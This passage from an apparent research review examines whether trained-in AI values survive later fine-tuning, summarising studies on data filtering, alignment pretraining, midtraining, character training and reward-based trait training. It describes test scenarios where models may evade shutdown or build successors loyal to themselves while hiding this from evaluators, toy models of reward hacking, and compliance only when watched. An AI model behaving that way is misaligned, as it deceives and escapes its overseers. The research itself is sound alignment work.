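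Unlike in the biology experiment, filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. It also made them considerably more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking was effective in these tests, although it was the weaker safeguard against fine-tuning in the biology experiment.

The contrast fits the hypothesis, but the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that the result extends to large ones. The two experiments also differed in their filters, model sizes and training text, so the difference between knowledge and propensity is only one possible reason for the contrast. A cleaner test would be to filter both a body of facts and a propensity out of the same model's training text, then attack both.

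If the hypothesis is right, a developer can't make a model good by keeping it ignorant of evil. Filtering out text about misbehaving AI systems would still leave the much larger record of people misbehaving. The model would have to learn good values, and the question would be how firmly it can learn them.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

A filtered model might refuse badly, since it has to recognise a dangerous subject it hasn't studied. Rathi and Radford tested this with their models that had learned little medicine. They fine-tuned the largest ones, which already had chat training, to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

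The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking, the milder form of token filtering, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole medical documents removed generalised poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

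The success of token removal appears to contradict the finding that models that have read fewer toxic sentences are worse at recognising them. Rathi and Radford think the two tasks differ. A model without medical training can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic. Toxic sentences mostly use ordinary words, which a model will have seen even if it has never seen them used in a toxic way.

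The researchers checked this explanation with probes. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seemed to represent that a text was unfamiliar but not what it was about.

This limits what the result can do for values. An order to help rig an election uses words that any model knows, and it is wrong because of who is asking, for what purpose and against whose rights. A model can't detect that through unfamiliarity. Refusals that depend on unfamiliarity might also disappear once an attacker teaches the model the subject. Rathi and Radford didn't test whether the refusals survived this.

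### Removing the examples behind a trait

The hypothesis about propensities concerns pretraining text. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee asked whether filtering works any better in post-training, where the dataset is much smaller and a developer can inspect every example.

They started from a version of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights that had completed midtraining but not post-training. They turned it into an assistant with LoRA, using about 25,000 examples, or 1 percent of the data that Olmo's developers had used for this stage. They then picked seven traits in which the assistant differed from the model they had started with:

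- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal in politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling people that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the person

For each trait, they ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. Their methods included having a language model read every example, using probes, and estimating each example's influence from how it changed the weights. They then deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the assistant, and compared it with one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

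For most traits, the targeted deletion worked no better than the random one. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet deleting the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible didn't reduce how often the assistant told people their feelings were valid. Removing all bold type from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers that used it.

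Refusal was the main exception, since deleting the examples that seemed responsible for it did reduce it. Rosser and Lee also trained an assistant on coding problems alone. Most traits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, but refusals didn't increase. When they added to the coding problems the examples they had identified as responsible for refusal, refusals came back.

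The ranking methods can find a trait's source when the trait has a distinct one. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced this only to 13.9 percent, but deleting the 6,000 that a language model judged most responsible for the harmful answers reduced it to zero.

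### Elicited traits and taught refusals

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the traits were already in the model, bundled in the character of a typical assistant. On this view, almost any assistant training elicits the whole bundle, while refusal has to be taught with its own examples. Midtraining had included plenty of assistant-like text, including a dataset the developers later used for some of their post-training examples. Just starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay" moved it towards the assistant on the traits in general but didn't increase refusals.

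They considered another explanation, that every training example carries a faint trace of each trait, so no deletion could remove every trace. To help decide between the two explanations, they repeated part of the experiment on a version of Olmo that had not been through midtraining. Deleting examples worked somewhat better on that version, especially for the trait of telling people their feelings are valid. This fits the idea that the character forms in midtraining, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

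Of the seven traits, refusal is closest to the values that might restrain a developer, and it also depended most on a small, identifiable set of examples. A developer who wanted an assistant that refused less could leave those examples out. Other traits survived the deletion of data, which suggests that a disposition can be hard to remove this way even though it involves no missing knowledge. Leaving out the examples that mention honesty or respect for legal limits might change little if those values belonged to the same bundle as the surviving traits.

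Refusal also complicates the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues, because filtering removed it even though it needs no precise knowledge. Filtering seems to have worked here because the behaviour comes from a small set of examples. Such behaviours usually involve precise knowledge, but they don't have to. Even a small set of examples doesn't guarantee that filtering will work. Telling people that their feelings are valid also seemed to be partly taught in post-training, but deleting the likely examples from the midtrained model's data didn't remove it.

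However, Rosser and Lee only deleted examples. They didn't train the model on the opposite behaviour, as a developer trying to reverse a value would. That would have been a much harder test, and a few hundred answers deliberately written without bold type might have removed the formatting quickly.

The test was also small. Each trait had only 100 questions, and the assistant gave a usable answer to 49 percent of them, compared with 98 percent for the finished Olmo assistant. Some of what looked like a trait may have been the model's growing ability to behave like a chatbot at all. One deletion seemed to remove the habit of citing ethical frameworks, but that run had largely failed to produce an assistant. With the full dataset and full training, more traits might prove to be taught.

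### Unwilling and unable

The argument about values depends on the assumption that if a model can represent an action, it could easily be made to take it. Philosophers have studied a similar assumption about people. We say someone "cannot" do something both when they don't know how and when they can't bring themselves to do it, and the second inability can be just as reliable as the first.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) discusses David Hume's example of a person who would rather destroy the whole world than scratch a finger. Most people could not make that choice under any circumstances, even with the power and skill to carry it out. They understand perfectly well what it would involve, but they find it what Frankfurt calls "unthinkable". He calls the limits that rule it out volitional necessities and traces them to what people can't help caring about. *Volitional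 Necessity and Volitional Shift* discusses another of Frankfurt's examples, Martin Luther's declaration "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther knew that in one sense he was able to do otherwise.

Bernard Williams's 1993 essay *Moral incapacity* examines what people mean when they say, usually as praise, that someone was not capable of acting in a certain way. His central cases are people who consider an action and find that they can't do it. He sets aside people who couldn't have done it because it would never have occurred to them.

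Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), explains how Williams separates moral incapacities from other inabilities. People treat a physical inability as a fact to plan around, as when someone who can't get to work in five minutes allows an hour. A moral incapacity is a conclusion they reach, or could have reached, by thinking about what to do. Someone with a moral incapacity won't try to do the thing, whereas someone with a psychological block would try and fail. In Altshuler's example, a constable asks a butler with a general disposition to be honest whether the master is at home, and the butler finds that only the true answer is possible.

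A model that has never read any virology resembles the person who lacks the means, because it attempts an answer and gets it wrong. A model with a firm value would resemble the butler. The comparison requires only that the two models differ in how their behaviour arises and what would change it. It doesn't require a model to care about anything or have a will.

Refusal training often produces something that fits neither description well. Williams holds that a moral incapacity must follow from a person's other dispositions, at least in the sense that reasoning from them would lead to it. A stock refusal that has little connection to the rest of what a model has learned doesn't meet this condition. How easily such refusals can be removed is therefore poor evidence of how easily a developer could remove a value that shaped the model's reasoning across many situations.

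### Whether an unwilling model could be costly to change

A person's dispositions can be very hard to change even when the person lacks no knowledge. A lifelong pacifist who once trained as a soldier still knows how to fire a rifle, but persuading that person to shoot someone might take years or prove impossible. So the difficulty of reversing a disposition doesn't have to come from something missing, and the argument's last step needs separate evidence.

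But the philosophical accounts are about what people can change in themselves. Williams holds that "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity", and Frankfurt that nobody can start or stop loving something simply by deciding to. Even this is disputed. Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that people do have a freedom to change what they care about, and *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) lists among the difficulties for Williams's view doubt about whether people like Luther are really incapable.

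A developer doesn't need to persuade the model to agree, because fine-tuning changes its weights directly. The developer can also measure the result, repeat the training, and start again from a saved copy if it goes wrong. Nobody can do this to the pacifist. Even if a value were an incapacity in Williams's sense, so that no prompt or argument would change the model's behavior, an afternoon of training could still remove it.

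A value would take a lot of training to reverse only if something about the model made the change large, even though the new behaviour is simple to describe. This could happen if many other behaviours depend on the value. Frankfurt's account of the desire to stay alive illustrates this kind of dependence. People don't reason their way to that desire, but it gives them reasons in every area of life, and someone who lost it would have to find new reasons for many ordinary decisions. If a model's honesty played a similar part in how it writes code, reports results and gives advice, training it to deceive might damage those abilities, and repairing them would take more training.

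Such connections could also make a value easier to reverse. Training on reckless financial advice led to emergent misalignment, presumably because the model had learned to connect different kinds of bad behaviour. If a model's good habits all depended on a single disposition that a few thousand examples could shift, a developer wouldn't have to overcome each habit separately. A value made of separately learned habits would avoid that weakness, but would be less likely to guide the model in situations its training never covered.

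## The case for laying values down before post-training

Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to slip back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. This tendency weakens refusals, because developers add them late in training, but it would help preserve a value learned in pretraining. If a developer trained that value out, the model would still tend to return to it, and later training for an unrelated purpose might even bring it back.

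Teaching values before post-training might also help because many post-training examples fit more than one motive. A model that learns to decline a request for help with a fraud could be learning to avoid harm, or only to avoid certain words. If pretraining has already given it a detailed picture of AI systems that avoid harm, it may be more likely to learn to avoid harm, and its later skills may come to depend on that value. *Alignment Pretraining* adds that a model which starts post-training close to the intended values has less chance to pick up a bad goal early on and then hide it from its trainers, but leaves that idea to future work.

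If this account is right, values a model learns early and from many examples should outlast values added late, and training the early values out should take a lot of data.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The team trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens, and varied the text about AI systems. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI and hostile machines, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems acting in high-stakes situations, badly for one model and well for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and explained why the system had rejected the alternative.

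The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. In every question, the bad option offers some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The table gives the share of bad choices on those questions before and after post-training. The last column shows the results with an added prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

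| Text about AI | Before post-training | After | After, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good conduct added in the last 1% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
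| Bad conduct added in the last 1% | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Adding documents about good conduct cut bad choices from 45 to 9 percent, while filtering cut them only to 31 percent. The rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on the 1,503 questions with no matching documents, so the model had not just memorised answers. But the effect may be fairly narrow, since scores on a standard personality test hardly changed. Adding 880 million tokens of stories with kindly AI companions instead did much less than adding the documents about specific high-stakes choices.

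Every model then went through the same post-training, which included over two million example conversations followed by DPO. When prompted for good conduct, the model trained on the good-conduct documents made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so they taught either model little about deception or seeking power.

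The team also tested three finished models that other developers had trained without these documents. With the same prompt, Llama 2 7B made bad choices 18.8 percent of the time, Olmo 3 7B 13.3 percent and Olmo 2 7B 7.7 percent. These models differ from the experimental ones in many other ways, but the Olmo results show that a developer can get similar scores by other means. Training on the good-conduct documents also slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points.

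### What further training did to the value

To test whether the value would last, the team trained the finished models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same throughout. That is encouraging compared with the result from Guo and colleagues, who largely removed refusals with 100 harmless examples, although choosing between two written options is a different test from responding to a harmful request.

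However, the result counts against the idea that models slip back towards pretraining. Post-training had lowered the ordinary model's rate of bad choices from 45 to 35 percent, and that rate should have risen again if the model had slipped back, but it didn't. The good-conduct model's rates before and after post-training were so close that any slippage would have been hard to see. The value was stable in this test, but so was the ordinary model's improvement, which came from post-training alone.

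In a harsher test, the good-conduct documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. All four began to behave badly on unrelated questions after each kind of training, and none was consistently better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the good-conduct model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

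Training on bad advice was the closest the team came to deliberately reversing the value. The study didn't measure how many tokens of more direct training, on documents about AI systems behaving badly or on answers that chose the bad option, would bring the good-conduct model to the ordinary model's level. But the bad advice made the models choose the bad option much more often on the original questions, even though it had nothing to do with shutdown, successors or seeking power. Training aimed directly at the value would presumably work at least as well.

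### Half a billion tokens at the end

In one version of the experiment, the team added the good-conduct documents only after midtraining, in a final stage of one billion tokens. Half of those tokens came from synthetic documents and half from the midtraining text. After post-training, this model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time without a prompt, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout. With the prompt, the two rates were almost identical. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the other model.

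This suggests that a developer who wants to instil a value can start from an existing model and try several versions without repeating pretraining. It also weakens the claim that such a value would be expensive to remove. The team puts the price of training at about $65 per billion tokens, and the price of generating half a billion tokens of documents at about $250. If that is enough to install a value on top of 550 billion tokens of other text, a similar sum might install the opposite one. When the team trained the ordinary model on 500 million tokens about bad conduct, its rate of bad choices rose from 45 to 74 percent.

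A value spread through all of pretraining might resist change more than the ordinary model did. The good-conduct results hint at this. Post-training raised the rate of bad choices by about 14 points in the model that had read the documents last, but by only 4 in the model that had read them throughout. The bad-conduct results point the other way. When the documents came last, post-training shrank the gap between that model and the ordinary one from 29 points to 11, so over a third of the effect survived. But after post-training, the model that had read them throughout made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. The team suggests that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li, Chen and colleagues had found with toxic text.

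At least before post-training, the timing of the documents mattered more than their quantity. The later they came, the more they changed the model, in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of Ji and colleagues, in which the amount of data behind a behaviour determines how strongly it persists. But the team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

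### A charter and a profit motive

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, where they trained models against what midtraining had taught them. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews of sailors. A clerk can follow one of two motives, to pick the cheapest crew or to follow a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any special skill the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to break ties.

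Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion weights. Its training went through 47.5 million tokens of these documents four times, 190 million in all, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After some general training as an assistant, it learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In one example, the correct crew was the only one skilled enough for the voyage and also the cheapest, at 405 coins. The test used voyages on which the two motives led to different choices.

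The midtraining had the intended effect. The model that had read about the charter followed it in 90 percent of the test cases, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent. Then the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After training on this mixture, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

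The paper gives the size of this conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. Some of the difference may come from whether the count includes both passes through the examples. Even the largest figure is less than 0.1 percent of the 190 million tokens of midtraining. The model learned only from the clerk's answers, about 2 percent of each example, so at most a few thousand tokens taught it to prefer profit.

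The two charter models were almost indistinguishable in conversation. The one that now mostly chose the cheapest crew did just as well on a quiz about the charter, recited its rules when asked how it would pick a crew, and was about as likely to say that it would put rules before profit. Midtraining had taught it the charter, and 164 examples were enough to stop it following the charter. The refusal experiments show the same contrast between knowledge and disposition, but here a single training run produced both sides of it. An outsider who checks a model's values by asking about them could therefore miss a change like this entirely.

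### Overturned, or never firmly learned

The conflicting examples were part of the same training that taught the model to do the task, so the model never went from reliably following the charter to not following it. The fall from 90 to 13 percent therefore doesn't show the reversal of an established value. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter at each point, including a version midtrained only on unrelated text.

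| Midtraining | Before the task examples | After examples that fit both motives | After 2% favoured profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 33% | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 38% | 89% | 17% |
| Unrelated text | 16% | 37% | 5% |

Before learning the task, the charter model followed the charter in only a third of cases, partly because about a quarter of its answers were unreadable. But it also often chose a crew that fitted neither motive. The documents seem to have given the model a strong leaning, which the task examples then turned into a habit. When 98 percent of those examples fit both motives, only the other 2 percent provide evidence about which one the clerk should follow. So the experiment mainly tests how a model settles on a motive, and is weaker evidence of how hard a settled motive is to change.

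A cleaner test of reversal would start with the model that already follows the charter 90 percent of the time and train it on the 164 conflicting examples. Its adherence might last longer, but the refusal experiments give little reason to expect this, because those models already refused almost all harmful requests before ten to a hundred examples undid that behavior.

Raising the amount of midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion increased charter-following after the conflicting examples by only four points, which suggests that weak learning of the charter was not the main problem. In another test, a tenth of the examples favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Most of the effect of midtraining disappeared, even though the examples supported the two motives equally.

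The profit motive was harder to remove. After 2 percent of the examples favoured the charter, the model trained on text about profit still chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on unrelated text. Baines and colleagues found such clear resistance in only one of the cases they tried. It may have helped that choosing the cheapest option is a common idea in ordinary text, whereas the charter was invented for the experiment.

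Midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The team left two of the charter's seven rules out of the task examples, in which the clerks always followed the charter. The model followed the missing rules in 53 percent of cases, up from 19 percent without the charter documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without worked examples. That is a problem for instilling a value meant to cover situations nobody has thought to demonstrate, such as an order from the developer's own leadership to help it seize power.

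The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from a single run. Baines and colleagues followed published methods, and they expect that leading companies have better ones.

### Where midtraining gave more protection

Midtraining did better when Baines and colleagues reran model spec midtraining, a method Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. In this method, a model trains on documents about the specification of its intended values before it trains on examples of the behaviour. Baines and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, and replaced part of its roughly 10,000 training examples with answers that went against the specification. They then tested the model as an agent with opportunities to misbehave.

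When none of the examples opposed the specification, the midtrained model misbehaved 6 percent of the time. When 2 percent of them did, about 200 examples, it misbehaved 31 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a model that had skipped the midtraining. At 20 percent, the midtrained model misbehaved 67 percent of the time, as often as it had before any of this training. A second model, Qwen3-32B, didn't return to its starting level until 80 percent of the examples opposed the specification.

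Chloe Li and colleagues had reported even greater robustness, but their curve started at about 50 percent misbehaviour, which left little room for it to rise. When Baines and colleagues tested the released model, its misbehaviour rate was only about 3 percent.

Midtraining can make opposing examples much less effective. In the best case, it took thousands of them to cancel the benefit, but the rest of the examples still supported the intended values. A developer who wanted to remove the values would leave out the supporting examples, and any company that trains models can easily afford a few thousand opposing ones.

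Baines and colleagues summarise several other teams' work, which reached different conclusions about how well the effects of midtraining survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its constitution improved its behaviour as an agent in situations it hadn't trained on, and that this improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models went on to learn extended reasoning, and saw no clear gains on more realistic tests. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure. The training recipes vary widely and are not always public, so it is hard to tell which differences matter.

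### Compassion for animals

Two studies of a value that companies rarely train for suggest that the subject of later training matters as much as its amount. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, graded by another language model, the first copy scored 76.8 percent and the second 40.4 percent.

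The lead didn't last through further training on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent after 2,500 examples, and 52.2 and 51.7 percent after 5,000, a difference too small to be significant. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the early lead isn't clear evidence that documents work better than examples. After the further training, the model was still more compassionate towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people.

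Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognise that this seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the good-conduct documents kept most of their effect through far more post-training. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. The amount of text could also explain it, since their documents came to about five million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount in the other study.

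Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, compared two kinds of fine-tuning. They started with a model that had been trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals and scored 60.2 percent on the English questions in an updated version of the same test. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness cut the score to 35.7 percent. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 programming examples instead, it scored 65.2 percent, which was not significantly different from its starting score. The gap was almost as large on questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

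They also tried reinforcement learning, with 1,500 prompts of each kind, and tested the resulting models on questions in all the languages. The model trained for helpfulness scored 15.4 percent and the one trained on programming scored 30.3 percent. Judging from its separate results in English and other languages, the starting model would have scored roughly 44 percent on that set, so training on programming did not preserve the value here. The two runs used different systems to score the answers, which makes it harder to attribute the gap between them to the subject of the training.

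The helpfulness examples may have weakened more than compassion. The model also got worse at other moral questions, and its score fell by 33 points on questions that test whether it limits its concern to beings that could plausibly feel something. A model that had only become less compassionate should have scored higher on those questions. Perhaps the model had learned to give short, direct answers that left out the considerations the grader was looking for.

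Still, the contrast helps explain why the good-conduct models were stable under further training. *Alignment Pretraining* used multiple-choice questions and Python programming for that training, and programming examples were also the ones that left compassion for animals intact. Later training seems to damage a value most when it covers related material, such as conversations in which the value would affect the answer. A developer trying to remove a value would choose that kind of data.

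### Safety judgements throughout the text

The experiments so far added documents about good conduct in the hope that the model would apply the lesson to itself. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues instead had a model practise a safety check throughout pretraining. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into passages of about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each one as safe or unsafe. They kept the labels in the training text and followed each unsafe label with a marker that ends the document. The 1.7-billion-weight model therefore learned to judge what it had just written and to stop if it was unsafe. Post-training used the same format.

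Li and colleagues then fine-tuned their model on harmful requests with harmful answers, a test that *Alignment Pretraining* did not include. Both these attacks and fine-tuning on harmless data succeeded less often than they did against a model with ordinary pretraining and post-training.

Adding safety judgements to training text might do more than removing harmful statements, and an experiment by Li and colleagues shows why. They invented a set of drugs and their effects, and counted an answer as harmful if it told someone which drug would cause a particular injury. They removed every statement of that kind from the training text of a model with 135 million weights. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers 43.2 percent of the time, because it could work them out from ordinary statements about side effects. Adding safety judgements to the same text cut this to 2.2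 percent, and the model remained good at answering safe questions. Removing every mention of a harmful effect also reduced harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell to 54 percent, about 20 points below that of a model trained on all the text.

This is some of the best evidence that a disposition can hold up better if a model practises it from the start of training. But the comparison with the ordinary 1.7-billion-weight model doesn't show how much of the benefit came from pretraining, because that model had no safety judgements in post-training either. Li and colleagues also designed the defence for a company whose customers can fine-tune a model only through the company's service. The company itself could get around the defence by letting the model keep writing after an unsafe label, or by fine-tuning it on harmful answers in which every passage is labelled safe.

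## The case for values reinforced by later training

How much a model uses a value may matter more than when the model learned it. Long training could create the kind of dependence that Frankfurt describes in people's desire to stay alive. If honesty helps a model earn reward in millions of attempts at programming, research and medical advice, many of its working habits might depend on honesty, which would make it hard to train out.

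This view would gain support if a model with a reinforced value needed more opposing training to lose that value than a model that had received the same amount of other training. It would also gain support if removing the value damaged the model's other abilities.

### How reward strengthens a habit

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an AI safety research group, reduces reinforcement learning to a choice among a few behaviours. The model's preference for behaviour i is a number θᵢ, and a higher number gives the behaviour a higher probability πᵢ. Each step of training changes the preference by an amount proportional to

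πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the reward for that behaviour and r̄ is the average reward for everything the model currently does. A behaviour grows stronger if it earns more than the average, and it grows faster if the model already chooses it often.

Suppose an honest and a dishonest way of doing a task earn the same reward, and failing earns less. Training makes both ways more likely at the expense of failure, but the one that starts ahead gains faster, so its lead keeps growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves this for an idealised case. Training on unrelated tasks could therefore strengthen a value, as long as the value never reduces the model's reward.

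They also proved that every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. In Geodesic's example, honest work earns a reward of 0.8, because some tasks are too hard for the model, and cheating earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at first learns to do the tasks honestly, but enough further training makes it cheat. In this simple model, a head start for honest work can only delay that outcome.

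The same rule gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to a forbidden behaviour and 0 to the only alternative, and let p be the probability that the model chooses the forbidden one. The log-odds of the forbidden behaviour rise at a rate proportional to 2p(1 − p). This rate is close to zero when p is small, because reward strengthens a behaviour only when the model tries it. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 takes about nine times as long as raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

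The developer could instead write examples of the forbidden behaviour and train the model to imitate them. The rate is then proportional to 2(1 − p), which is highest when the behaviour is rare, and starting from the lower probability adds only about 40 percent to the training needed. So making a behaviour very rare protects well against training with rewards but poorly against training on examples. Real models choose among far more than two behaviours, but this may partly explain why a few examples can undo a refusal that a model gives almost every time.

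Reward can also strengthen a habit in situations the training never covers. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on the A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on the B questions. The researchers deliberately built this link between habits. If similar links form by themselves, rewarding honest reports about code might also reinforce honesty elsewhere.

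### Character training

Character training is meant to build such links directly. The developer describes a consistent character, often in a document called a constitution, and trains the model to behave that way across many situations. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained models on answers given in character and then on synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters set only by instructions in the prompt.

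*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used this kind of training to make models more cautious about risk. The caution carried over from decisions about money to those about computing time and, more weakly, saving lives. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution, which fits the idea that repetition builds the habit. But a disposition that spreads widely or withstands a hostile prompt may still be easy to train away.

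### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most ambitious test so far, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They then had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. For example, the model being trained might have to help someone stop taking a medication safely, or plan a risky software update in stages. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

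These conversations made up 5 percent of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on standard data alone. The model trained on the traits scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model, and did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of honesty, safety and similar qualities. Another model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on a representative set of those tests, so the improvement came from rewarding the traits.

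The traits also seem to be linked. A model whose trait training covered only health did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that measures cheating on impossible programming tasks. However, across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated (about 0.11 on average). The links may be too weak for one trait to keep many others stable.

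To see whether the traits would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They gave the same training to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. The best possible score is 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
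| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On the two health tests, which measure what the harmful training targeted, scores fell by an average of 0.26 with trait training and 0.33 without it. On the three general tests, they fell by an average of 0.10 with trait training and 0.36 without it. Trait training did little to protect the targeted behaviour, but it did much more to keep the damage from spreading to other behaviour.

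This answers the worry that if values are linked, a developer could weaken all of a model's good habits by training against one. But a developer who wanted to remove a particular value would train against it directly, so the health scores are a better guide to how long it would last. The scores also come from one fixed amount of harmful training, so they don't show how much more it would have taken for the two models to score the same.

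### The missing control

The two models in the fine-tuning test differed in more than the traits. One had been through a large amount of reinforcement learning, 95 percent of it standard, and the other had had none. Any reinforcement learning on that scale might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result preliminary in OpenAI's summary of the work. The obvious next step is to give the same harmful training to the model trained with equal compute on standard data, which the team had already built for its other tests.

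They did use that model to test resistance to prompts. When it was told to act as a bad medical adviser, its score on a set of health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. With equal compute, trait training roughly halved the drop. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) gives similar evidence. A model rewarded for moral reasoning became much better at resisting hostile personas, but a model given random rewards and the same exposure to those personas did not.

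Both results suggest that what training rewards matters, as well as how much training there is. But they don't settle the question about fine-tuning. If the volume of training were the main cause, reinforcement learning would entrench bad values just as readily as good ones, and a developer could use more of it to entrench replacement values.

### Honesty that depends on the reward

Training may also reinforce something other than the intended value. A model rewarded for honesty on many tasks could become honest, or it could become good at working out what its grader rewards. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that a model learns a rewarded norm as a penalty for breaking it, and that no scored test can distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when someone might notice a violation.

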